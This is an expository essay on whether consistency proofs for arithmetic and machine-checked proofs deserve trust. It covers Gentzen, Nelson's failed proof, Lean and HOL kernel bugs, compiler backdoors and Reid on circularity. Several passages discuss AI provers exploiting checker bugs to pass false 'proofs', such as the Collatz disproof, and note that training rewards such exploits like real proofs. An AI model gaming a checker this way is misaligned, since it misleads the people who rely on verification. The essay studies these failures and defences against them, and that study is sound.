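Waxman still doubts that Gentzen achieved what he called a "real vindication" of arithmetic. That would require a general view of mathematics that supports Gentzen's premise without supporting PA more directly. Waxman considers three candidates and finds that none fits. On the most widely accepted account, finitism justifies PRA and nothing beyond it. Predicativism, which forbids defining a set in terms of a collection that contains it, usually takes PA for granted. Constructivism, which accepts that something exists only if we can construct it, supports a version of arithmetic too weak to prove Gentzen's premise. Stronger constructive theories include that arithmetic, and a simple translation gives anyone who accepts it a reason to accept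 PA as well, without Gentzen's proof. Waxman admits that the argument is not conclusive, since someone may yet propose a better candidate.

Chow's argument for the countdown principle illustrates the same difficulty. It uses induction on the statement "every countdown of this height ends", which is about all programs and can't be checked by a simple program. A doubter who rejects induction for complex statements therefore cannot use the argument. They could still find the principle obvious after playing with the lists for a while, and Gentzen's proof would then give them a reason to believe that arithmetic is consistent.

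### If one system is consistent, so is another

A relative consistency proof shows that if a system A is consistent, so is another system B. The proof gives us reason to believe B is consistent only if we already have some trust in A. It also shows that if B is inconsistent, so is A.

The constructivist version of arithmetic gives a good example. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but does without the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Gödel and Gentzen independently found a way to translate PA into it:

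- Put "not not" in front of every equation, every "or" statement and every "there is" statement.
- Each theorem of PA then becomes a theorem of Heyting arithmetic.
- So a proof of 0 = 1 in PA would become a proof of "not not 0 = 1". Heyting arithmetic also proves "not 0 = 1", so it would contradict itself.

Someone who suspected that excluded middle might make arithmetic inconsistent can stop worrying, but the same suspicion about induction remains, since both systems include induction.

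Harvey Friedman addressed mathematicians who think that logicians' systems are artificially strong. Chow reports his result that if PA is inconsistent, so is a weak base theory combined with a standard theorem of analysis: every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. The theorem implies that such a subsequence exists even when no program could compute one. This lets us construct sets such as the set of all programs that halt, and by repeating the construction we can recover PA's induction for complex formulas. Mathematicians who use the theorem without hesitation therefore have no good reason to treat PA as suspect.

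Gentzen's proof also uses one system to prove the consistency of another. In the comments on the blog post *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, Baez (2011) explains that if PA turned out to be inconsistent, Gentzen would have carried out a correct proof in an inconsistent system.

### Theories that trust the theory before

If each theory's consistency has to be proved in another theory, we can study the sequence of theories this produces. In 1939 Alan Turing studied sequences in which each new theory adds a statement that the previous one is consistent, as PA+1 does for PA. After infinitely many steps, we can combine all the theories so far into one, add a statement that the combined theory is consistent, and continue. In 1962 Solomon Feferman studied sequences that add a stronger principle, called uniform reflection. For each formula F, the new theory gains an axiom that for every number n,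 if the previous theory proves F(n), then F(n) holds.

Each theory in such a sequence proves things that the earlier ones cannot, including that the earlier ones are consistent. If PA is sound, so are its successors, provided we take the steps in a legitimate order. Someone who trusts PA therefore gains new theorems. But every theory in the sequence contains PA, so if PA has a contradiction, they all do. Their proofs that PA is consistent give no independent evidence to someone who doubts it.

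Turing also found that these sequences can appear to prove far more than they do. Take any true statement that every number has some checkable property P. There is a sequence that proves it just one step after the first infinite combination. This sounds like a way to settle Goldbach's conjecture, but it depends on a trick in the program that lists the theories:

1. The program lists PA, PA plus Con(PA), and so on, while checking whether 0, 1, 2 and so on have P.
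2. If it ever finds a number without P, it adds an axiom stating that the combination of everything on its own list is consistent. Call this combination U.
3. The next theory is U plus Con(U). It can reason that if some number lacked P, U would prove its own consistency, and so by Gödel's theorem U would be inconsistent.
4. But Con(U) is an axiom of the new theory. So it concludes that every number has P.

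The proof is valid, but to know that the program lists only legitimate theories, we must already know that every number has P. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) argues that Turing's theorem shows how central Con(PA) is to knowledge of arithmetic, but grants that the theorem depends on how we describe the sequence. That dependence is a serious weakness, because the result comes from the description rather than from the consistency statements.

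Feferman and others therefore required that an earlier theory in the sequence prove that an ordering has no infinite countdown before we extend the sequence along it. Halbach (2026) explains in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that starting from PA and adding a notion of truth at each stage takes us as far as an ordinal called Γ₀, which is much larger than ε₀. Beyond that, we have no suitable orderings. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) also reports that repeated reflection stops yielding new theorems at Γ₀. So even someone who trusts PA completely cannot keep gaining new knowledge from the sequence forever.

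### Voevodsky's doubts

In 2010 Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, gave a lecture called "What If Current Foundations of Mathematics Are Inconsistent?" Chow reports that Voevodsky found neither of the standard proofs convincing and seriously suspected that someone might one day find a contradiction in PA.

Voevodsky objected to the model proof because no program can decide whether an arbitrary arithmetical formula is true of the natural numbers. If someone proved both A and not-A, we might be unable to tell which was right by looking at the numbers, and we might then wonder whether A had a definite meaning. This is a real objection to line 1 of that proof, although it does not show where a contradiction might come from.

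Voevodsky objected that the countdown principle Gentzen used is supported only by a claim that it is self-evident, and that Gödel's theorem prevents us from proving it by the usual kinds of induction. Chow answers that Gentzen did give an argument for the principle, and that there is nothing unusual about it by normal mathematical standards. Chow thinks the objection makes sense only if a convincing consistency proof has to come from a system weaker than the one in question. On that assumption, Gödel's theorem rules out every consistency proof, so the objection is not specific to PA.

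Voevodsky may instead have disliked that we cannot, in general, compute when a countdown will end. Chow thinks this position is tenable but means giving up a lot of other mathematics. A standard system for computable mathematics cannot prove PA consistent, but it also cannot prove Brouwer's fixed-point theorem or Friedman's favourite theorem about sequences.

### Nelson's claim and the mistake in it

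Edward Nelson went further than Voevodsky in September 2011 and announced that he could derive a contradiction. He had long distrusted induction because he thought only a belief in the completed infinite collection of all numbers could justify it. Some simple rules generate numbers so large that we can state how many steps the calculation takes only by using numbers of the same kind. Nelson argued that assuming the calculation ends therefore takes for granted the kind of numbers it is supposed to produce.

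The announced proof used a theorem of Gregory Chaitin. The complexity of a number is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For every consistent theory T of the relevant kind, there is a limit ℓ such that T never proves of any particular number that its complexity is greater than ℓ. If T did, a program shorter than ℓ could search T's proofs for the first such proof and print the number it is about. That number would have complexity below ℓ, and T could also prove this, so T would be inconsistent.

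Nelson wanted to run this reasoning inside a weak theory of arithmetic. The theory could not assume its own consistency, because of Gödel's theorem. But Nelson believed it could rule out contradictions among proofs of limited complexity, so he tried to keep every proof in the argument within some limit. In the comments on Baez's post, Terence Tao showed that this leaves two options for the search program, neither of which works:

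- If the program searches all of the theory's proofs, it can be short, but the first proof it finds may be too complex. The resulting contradiction would lie outside the limit, where the theory cannot rule it out.
- If the program searches only proofs within the limit, the limit has to be part of the program. The argument needs more than 2 to the power ℓ different limits, and there are not enough short programs to go round. Some of the programs must be longer than ℓ, so they no longer show that the number they print has low complexity.

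A restricted version of a theory isn't necessarily simpler than the whole theory, because the restriction itself may take a lot of space to describe.

Nelson first defended the argument, then wrote to Tao, "You are quite right". On 1 October, four days after Baez's post, Nelson (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, told the FOM list that Tao and Daniel Tausk had found an error he could not repair, and that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem". Friedman (2011) asked how a wrong proof had passed a proof-checking program, as Nelson had earlier suggested it had. Nelson explained that the outline was only a plan for future work. Raatikainen (2011), a philosopher of logic, did not defend the proof but was not convinced that Tao and Tausk had found its true flaw.

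### A century without a contradiction

Mathematicians have used arithmetic for a very long time without finding a contradiction. How strongly this supports its consistency depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if one existed. Suppose we start with a 1 percent chance that PA is inconsistent. If we think mathematicians would have had a 90 percent chance of finding any contradiction by now, their failure to find one lowers the figure to about 0.1 percent. If we think they would have had only a 1 percent chance, the figure barely changes.

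There are reasons to think that if PA contained a contradiction, someone would probably have found it by now. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system within a decade of its publication. Set theory, which underlies most of mathematics, contains PA and would inherit any contradiction in it, so people working in many fields could have stumbled on one. A few capable people, like Nelson, have looked for one on purpose.

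In the LessWrong thread *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, one commenter counted Nelson's failure as further evidence for PA, since Nelson had tried hard. The commenter worried that his methods might work better against set theory, and put the probability of consistency at about 0.995 for PA and 0.99 for ZF, both close to their earlier estimates. Such a small change seems right, because one failed attempt adds little to a long record.

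Mathematicians do not sample PA's proofs at random. Almost all their arguments use induction for fairly simple formulas, so PA's most complex induction axioms have had hardly any testing. PA also has proofs far longer than any that people will ever write. The fact that nobody has found a contradiction is therefore much better evidence that PA has no short, natural contradiction than it is for Con(PA).

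Inferring Con(PA) from the record requires an explanation of the record. Chow imagines a strict formalist, Stefan, who treats mathematics as the manipulation of meaningless symbols. Stefan can regard PA's consistency as well confirmed, as a physicist regards the light-speed limit, but he cannot explain why mathematicians are so good at predicting which strings of symbols will never turn up. A more conventional mathematician can explain this by saying that the axioms are true. This is a good explanation, and if it is correct, PA has no long contradictions either. The truth of the axioms is also line 1 of the model proof, so the inductive evidence supports an assumption that we might otherwise have to accept without evidence.

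### Does accepting a theory commit us to its consistency?

Perhaps people who accept PA don't need a proof of its consistency, because they are already committed to believing it. Philosophers call this the implicit commitment thesis. In Walter Dean's 2015 version, which he formulated in order to criticise it, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is also committed to further statements that the axioms do not prove. The usual examples are the theory's consistency and the reflection principles.

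Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, distinguish two readings of "committed". On Dean's reading, people who accept a theory are *obliged* to accept the further statements, while on a weaker reading they are *entitled* to. Horsten (2021) defends the weaker reading in *On Reflection*. In his view, by reflecting on a theory we already accept, we can come to believe with good warrant that it is consistent, even though we have not justified the belief by an argument. He holds that we presuppose consistency in using the theory at all.

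Dean mainly objects that some people have principled reasons to accept one theory and stop there. A finitist may hold that PRA captures everything finitary reasoning can establish. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson holds that PA captures exactly the truths we can see from our basic idea of the natural numbers, and that Con(PA) takes us beyond that idea. If accepting a theory always obliges us to accept more, these positions are incoherent, which seems too quick a way to refute them.

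Nicolai and Piazza, in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, try to keep both the thesis and the positions. They propose a fixed core of commitments, such as the claim that the theory's axioms are true, and let the rest depend on why someone accepts the theory. Brauer, in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, argues for the thesis from the notion of mathematical certainty, in a way meant to avoid the difficulties Dean raised. Cezary Cieśliński has developed a formal theory of which sentences are believable for someone who accepts a given system. Głowacki and Łełyk prefer it to its main rivals, but think it cannot yet do everything he designed it to do.

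*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) shows that, given two modest-looking principles, accepting PA commits us to its consistency, Con(PA). The first is roughly that our commitments should not depend on how we list a theory's axioms. The second is that if F(0), F(1), F(2), ... are all visibly among the axioms, we are committed to "every number has F". For any particular number m and sentence A, PA proves "if m codes a proof of A, then A". We can therefore add all these sentences to PA's axioms without changing its theorems or, by the first principle, our commitments. The second principle then commits us to the general claim that whatever PA proves is true, and so to Con(PA).

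The argument is neat, but accepting the second principle concedes most of what was in dispute. Artemov's critics denied that we could infer the general statement from a proof of each case without a further assumption, and this principle is such an assumption.

Halbach has a more basic complaint, that "implicit commitment is a delusion." We accept PA, quickly form the idea of a structure in which its axioms are true, piece together an informal version of the model proof, and then forget that we used anything beyond PA. On this view, the belief in consistency may be reasonable, but it comes from the notion of truth that we added.

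Halbach also warns that the thesis can lead from a reasonable theory to a contradiction. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but anyone who accepts it and adds the claim that it is consistent gets an inconsistent theory. PA + ¬Con(PA) is unreasonable to begin with, though, so a better example starts with PA and adds natural axioms for "true". One such axiom says that "not A" is true exactly when A is not true, even for sentences A that themselves use the word "true". This theory proves no new statements of arithmetic. If we then add the claim that everything the theory proves by logic from its axioms is true, and repeat this for each new theory, all the arithmetical theorems are still true after any finite number of steps. But all these theories combined are ω-inconsistent, and one more step produces a contradiction.

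A defender can reply that the starting theory must have been unreasonable too, but would then have to explain how anyone could have known. PA does not face this problem if its axioms are true. Someone who believes they are true, and who follows the four lines of the model proof, should be at least as confident that PA is consistent as that its axioms are true. Someone who only finds PA useful has no such argument, and *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* treats this weaker attitude as a separate case with its own commitments. Voevodsky could have used PA every day because he found it useful and still wondered whether it was consistent.

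## Checking how a claim was produced

The advice in the LessWrong thread, to check the thinking behind a claim before accepting it, applies to formal proofs too. When a claim comes with one, there are three things to check:

- **The proof.** Does each line follow from earlier ones by the rules, and does the last line mean what people say it means?
- **The rules.** Do the axioms and rules of inference lead to truths?
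- **The machine.** Did the program, compiler and hardware that applied the rules apply them correctly?

Passing one check does not guarantee passing the others. A perfect computer could confirm that a proof in PA + ¬Con(PA) breaks no rules, even if the proof's last line is the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

Proof assistants are programs that help people write formal proofs and then check every step. They have forced logicians and programmers to think about all three questions.

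### A proof too long to read

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines someone handing over computer files that supposedly contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pollack asks how the files could give a reader any reason to believe the theorem.

In 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI model Claude had written for the proof assistant Lean. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the proof has 13 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it.

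Pollack divides the problem in two. A machine can answer the formal question of whether the files contain a correct derivation, but a person has to answer the informal question of whether the derived formula really is Fermat's Last Theorem. That person can skip all the lemmas and read only the final statement, any assumptions, and the definitions on which the statement depends. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the definitions are little more than those of the natural numbers, addition and powers.

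Pollack suggests reading the checker instead of the proof to establish trust in the machine's answer to the formal question. A program that only confirms explicit steps, and never searches for a proof, can be short enough to understand. This works only if the checker is shorter than the proofs. The computer scientist J Moore remarked that the code of NQTHM, an early prover, was longer than all the proofs anyone had checked with it, until Natarajan Shankar used it to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

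Many proof assistants have a small kernel, the only part of the program that can create an object of the type "theorem". The rest of the program can be large and unreliable, because it has to go through the kernel for every step. A bug in a search procedure may stop it from finding a proof, but it cannot turn a falsehood into a theorem unless the kernel or something it depends on is also at fault. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, has about 400 lines of code. Other systems write out the whole proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

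In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people must either accept a machine-checked proof on faith or reject it, whereas ordinary proofs gain credibility gradually as mathematicians discuss and use them. Pollack replies that machine-checked proofs can gain credibility gradually too, because many people can recheck the same derivation with different programs.

### What the rules assume

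Lean's rules are much stronger than PA's. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, compares them with ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations of set theory. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had already shown that Lean's rules are consistent if and only if this extension of ZFC is.

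Bresolin and Mamino point out that this is not enough to make Lean's theorems believable. ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are also consistent or inconsistent together, but nobody should believe a statement because the second system proves it. They therefore prove the stronger result that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. A mathematician who accepts the set theory's axioms should then accept any Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

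Fermat's Last Theorem requires less trust, because we only need Lean to be consistent. If the theorem were false, a calculation with particular numbers would refute it, so Lean could not prove it without being inconsistent. Consistency is not enough for the twin prime conjecture. If the pairs of primes ran out at some point, no finite calculation would show it, so a consistent system could wrongly prove that there are infinitely many.

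A proof can also add axioms of its own. In a discussion among Lean users about AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) wrote that this might sometimes be acceptable, for example when an axiom is used in place of a known result that is too hard to formalise. But Rute also wrote that each axiom makes the proof "twice as hard to trust".

### Proving that a checker is correct

Reading 400 lines of code carefully is feasible, but people miss things. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, therefore used HOL Light in 2006 to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. If higher-order logic (HOL) is consistent, Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving its own consistency, so Harrison proved two similar results:

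- HOL with an extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent. The axiom states that there is a size larger than that of the natural numbers, and that the set of all subsets of any smaller set is smaller too. HOL describes the natural numbers, sets of them, sets of those sets, and so on. The axiom provides a collection large enough to hold them all, which HOL cannot prove to exist.
- HOL proves that HOL *without its axiom of infinity* is consistent. Without that axiom, every type of object can be a finite set, and HOL can fit all of these into one infinite set.

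These results give a doubter little evidence about whether HOL's rules are consistent, but more about the program that implements them. Harrison reports that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming variables, and that such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

For example, a function might take a truth value called x and return an unrelated object also called x. The two variables are distinct because they have different types. If we replace the object's type with "truth value" without renaming either variable, they become the same variable, and the function returns its own input. A kernel that made this mistake could prove falsehoods. Harrison proved that HOL Light's renaming method is correct.

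A bug in HOL Light could in principle have produced the proof that HOL Light has no such bug, but Harrison considers it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would appear only in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but a very different design. However, the verification did not cover the rules for introducing definitions. It also did not account for the programming language allowing text strings to be changed after their creation, which weakened the protection around the kernel.

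Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* and separated two claims. The first is that the rules preserve truth, meaning that the conclusion holds in any model where the premises hold. HOL can prove this about its own rules because this claim does not imply that any models exist. The second is that HOL is consistent, and to prove it they need a model. They get one by assuming a universe of sets with an infinite member, which they state as an explicit "if" in their theorems instead of adding an axiom.

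This work led to Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct down to the machine code. As CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains, every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. The developers proved this in another prover, HOL4. "Valid" again means true in every model, so the result does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. To conclude that Candle will never export a contradiction, we also have to assume that higher-order logic has a model.

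The MetaCoq project used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to verify a checker for Coq's own core. Its developers assumed without proof that every calculation on a well-formed expression eventually ends. This assumption implies that Coq is consistent, so if Coq is consistent, it cannot prove the assumption.

Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean, and Carneiro and others are verifying it in Lean. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) lists some of Lean's more complicated data types among the parts still to formalise. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Lean from proving that the program applies Lean's rules correctly. But if all of Lean's rules together are consistent, Lean cannot prove that they are. To prove that, we need an assumption from outside Lean, such as the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

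### False theorems that passed the check

The Collatz conjecture states that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language.

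In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that two unrelated bugs were responsible. In certain definitions of data types, Lean's kernel failed to check one of the arguments. Nanoda did check that argument, but in another kind of expression it failed to check the name of a type. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the argument that Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and its current version no longer had it. Lean4Lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for these data types was translated from the kernel's.

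On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the trick. Writing the faulty definition as ordinary Lean code, instead of passing it directly to the kernel, produced an error message.

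People found several other faults in Lean in 2026, not all of them in the kernel. The one in the runtime was a memory error that is not known to let anyone prove a false statement.

| Reported or fixed | Where the fault was | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| April | The runtime, which supports every Lean program | An AI agent ran more than 105 million random tests |
| 22 July | The kernel | Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol |
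| 28 July | The kernel | Kumar found it, and Gopinathan reported it |
| September | A function that cuts pieces out of strings, outside the kernel | Trail of Bits found it while testing an AI code reviewer |

The April tests, described in *Who watches the watchers*, targeted a compression program verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code but did find one in the runtime beneath it. Trail of Bits used the September fault to make Lean display a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

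Lean's release notes (2026) state that exploiting the bug fixed on 22 July required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel. That bug did not affect Comparator, a tool that checks an exported proof against a trusted statement of the theorem. According to Lean's notes (2026) on its fix, the bug behind the Collatz disproof did affect Comparator. Those notes recommend using an up-to-date external checker as well.

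Older provers had similar problems. Harrison mentions mistakes in HOL's rules for definitions and in its handling of variables. He also mentions an announcement that a prover had solved an open problem, but people later traced the supposed solution to a bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

In slides from 2006, Harrison described a "robust view" that such bugs are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. That was reasonable when people found bugs only by accident, but it is less reassuring when a person or program is looking for a bug that will prove a chosen theorem.

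Lean's developers host a public collection of independent kernels, and Lean's presentation (2026) of the project notes that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. One test in the collection, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, is a small case of self-certification. A proof file includes rules for calculating with a data type, and a correct kernel derives those rules itself and compares them with the file's version. A badly written kernel that compares the file's rules with themselves always finds a match, so it accepts a proof of a contradiction.

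### How much an accepted proof is worth

Suppose that 70 percent of a prover's claims are true and come with correct proofs, and that the rest are false. A checker accepts every correct proof but also one bad proof in 1,000. The probability that an accepted claim is true is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.001)

or about 99.96 percent. Now suppose that the prover has learned to exploit the checker, so that one bad proof in five gets through. The figure falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92 percent. The prover is right as often as before and the checker's code has not changed. Only the kind of bad proof has changed.

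| Share of the prover's claims that are true | Bad proofs that the checker accepts | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 99.96% |
| 70% | 1 in 5 | 92% |
| 70% | All | 70% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 in 5 | 5% |

A checker that accepts everything gives us no reason to believe what it accepts, just as a system's proof of its own consistency gives us no reason to believe that the system is consistent.

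The last two rows show why surprising claims need a better checker. If only one in 100 of a prover's claims to have settled a famous problem is true, a claim that an exploitable checker accepts is still almost certainly false. Fermat's Last Theorem is at the other extreme. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so it would be true even if Lean had wrongly accepted Claude's proof. For a new theorem with a proof of 13 million lines, the checker might be almost our only evidence.

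All these rates are made up, and nobody can measure the real rate once and for all, because it depends on who writes the proofs. Training can also change it, because a prover rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof gets the same reward for an exploit as for a correct proof.

A second checker can help a great deal. If each of two checkers accepts one bad proof in five, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad proof in 25 gets past both, and the figure rises from 92 to about 98 percent. But the mistakes may not be independent, even when the bugs behind them are unrelated. A single proof exploited unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda.

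*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who wrote it. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone discovers that it is flawed. Max expects this to happen because training often produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat and people to find more bugs, but he thinks the tricks will be easy to spot because Lean lets users inspect a proof in many ways.

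### The compiler underneath

Someone who has read a kernel's source code has not read what the computer runs. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, and that compiler is itself the product of an earlier compiler. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how to hide an attack in this process:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
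2. Make a further change, so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both of these changes.
3. Compile this source code and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Remove both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler will insert the attack into every compiler it builds from that code. An attacker could target a proof checker in the same way, for example by making it accept any file that contains a certain phrase. Nobody could discover this by reading the source code of the checker or the compiler.

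The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

The compiler from step 1 will have different machine code from the suspect one because a different program translated it. But if the suspect compiler contains no hidden attack, both implement the same source code and should produce identical output, as long as compilation involves no random choices. A hidden attack would make the outputs differ, unless the unrelated compiler contained a matching attack. Identical outputs show only that the suspect compiler's machine code corresponds to its source code, which may still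 have bugs.

Pollack similarly recommends compiling a proof checker with different compilers and running it on different kinds of computer. Pollack finds it "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake, but notes that a bug in the checker itself would appear on all of them. Using several kernels helps with both platform errors and bugs in the checker. Lean's reference kernel is written in C++ and nanoda in Rust, so a corrupted C++ compiler would not normally affect nanoda.

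Verifying a compiler is another way to avoid having to trust it. Kumar (2016) describes a verified compiler for the programming language CakeML and a verified HOL kernel designed to run with it. Candle builds on this work, so its correctness theorem covers the machine code as well as the source.

Pollack thinks verification cannot justify the whole stack of hardware and software. A proof of the stack's correctness would be far too long to read, so we would need a proof checker to believe it, and whether to trust a proof checker was the original question. Pollack suggests that a very simple computer, which a person could fully understand, might avoid this circularity. Even then, the proof would be about a model of the hardware, and we can learn whether a real chip behaves like the model only through physics and experiment. Reading a proof on paper also depends on something physical, since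 our memory and eyesight have to work, but we rarely ask for a theory of the brain before believing a proof.

### Being accurate and being trusted

Lean's kernel had a bug while people trusted it, and a flawless checker might have no users because nobody has a reason to trust it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, build a theorem on this difference. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

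- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people **trust** a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem states that no system can have all three. The proof concerns the task of deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it eventually stops on every input. Let A be a system for this task. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, which we can call g, whose input is a program P together with a text R. It works as follows:

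1. Check whether R is a genuine step-by-step record of A examining P. If it is not, stop.
2. If the record ends with the answer "well-behaved", run P on the input (P, R) and return something different from what P returns.
3. If the record ends in any other way, stop.

If A is accurate, g always stops. The only step that could run forever is the one that runs P, and g runs P only when A has classified it as well-behaved, which means P stops.

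But A can never call g well-behaved. If it did, there would be a record R of that. On the input (g, R), g would then run itself on that same input and return something different from its own result, which is impossible. So an accurate A never gives the correct answer about g. People who trust A can give that answer, because they assume A is accurate and can follow the argument that g then always stops.

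This is Gödel's argument applied to programs. People who trust A are in the same position as PA+1, which assumes that PA can be trusted. Training A to recognise g does not help, because the new system has its own g. In a version with a time limit, for any number of steps N, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within N steps, yet an accurate A needs almost N steps to reach that answer.

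Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds can do what no machine can. They claim only that people who trust an accurate system can solve some problem that the system cannot. They acknowledge that such problems are worst cases, and that the system could still solve a vast number of others.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of trust, under which it does not matter whether the assumption of accuracy comes from a proof, a good track record or something else. If someone assumes A is accurate because they like its logo, and A happens to be accurate, they count as having a provably correct solution for g. We would normally say they have proved only that g always stops if A is accurate. A might be able to prove that too, but it can only answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", so it cannot state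 a conditional result.

Trust also usually comes in degrees. Someone who is 99 percent confident that A is accurate can be at least 99 percent confident that g always stops, without having a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan do prove a version for systems that give probabilities, which only have to be within 0.25 of the correct figure. This lowers the accuracy required of the system, but people who trust it still have to assume outright that it is that accurate.

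Finally, ordinary trust is usually limited to certain tasks. Mathematicians who have used Lean for years have good evidence about how it handles normal proofs, but much less about how it handles a file designed to exploit its kernel. The definition requires them to assume that A is right about every program, including programs like g that are built around A itself.

The definition does suit an institution that adopts a checker as its final authority. If a journal counts a theorem as proved whenever Lean accepts it, its editors assume outright that Lean is accurate, even if they privately doubt it. Under that policy, they would have had to accept in July 2026 that the Collatz conjecture is false.

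## Whether a source of belief can show itself reliable

A second proof checker can test the first, and a verified compiler can remove another source of error, but someone still has to read and interpret the result. If we keep asking why we should trust each check, we eventually have to rely on our own eyesight, memory and reasoning.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that nobody could prove these faculties trustworthy. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he wrote that using reasoning to prove that our reason does not deceive us is like settling whether a man is honest by asking him. Even a mathematical demonstration would not help, because we would have to trust our reason to judge the demonstration. Reid made the same complaint about René Descartes, who had worried that a malignant being might have given him deceptive faculties. Descartes tried to rule this out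 by proving that God exists and is not a deceiver, but deceptive faculties could have misled him in that proof too.

Reid still thought we should trust our faculties. He held that they "are not fallacious", and counted this as a first principle, a truth we accept without deriving it from others. He also argued that sceptics are inconsistent if they trust consciousness about what they are thinking but distrust their senses and memory, because any reason to trust consciousness is an equally good reason to trust the other two. This is a fair objection to such sceptics, but it does not show that any of the faculties is reliable.

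Reid also called such principles self-evident. Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, objects that we cannot see that perception is generally reliable just by understanding the claim. When I look at a tree, it is evident to me that there is a tree in front of me, but that is a much smaller claim.

### Using perception to check perception

A simple case illustrates Reid's problem. Suppose you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I want to know whether you saw correctly. I could look for myself, but then I would be relying on perception to check perception. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers some ways around this. A camera could record the scene, but someone would have to look at the photographs. A very advanced ecology might predict that a goldfinch would be there, but people would have developed it from observations and would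 need more observations to apply it to this window.

Less direct arguments have the same difficulty. Perception helps us predict and control events, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them, which would be surprising if perception were unreliable. But we look to see whether a prediction came true, and we listen to other people to learn whether they agree with us.

Alston calls an argument for the reliability of a source of belief epistemically circular if we have to rely on that source to accept the argument's premises. This differs from ordinary logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. A track-record argument for perception has premises such as "On Monday she believed that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was". From thousands of these, we might find that 97 percent of the beliefs were true and conclude that perception is reliable.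 That conclusion is not one of the premises, but we relied on perception to establish them.

Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but does not claim to have proved it.

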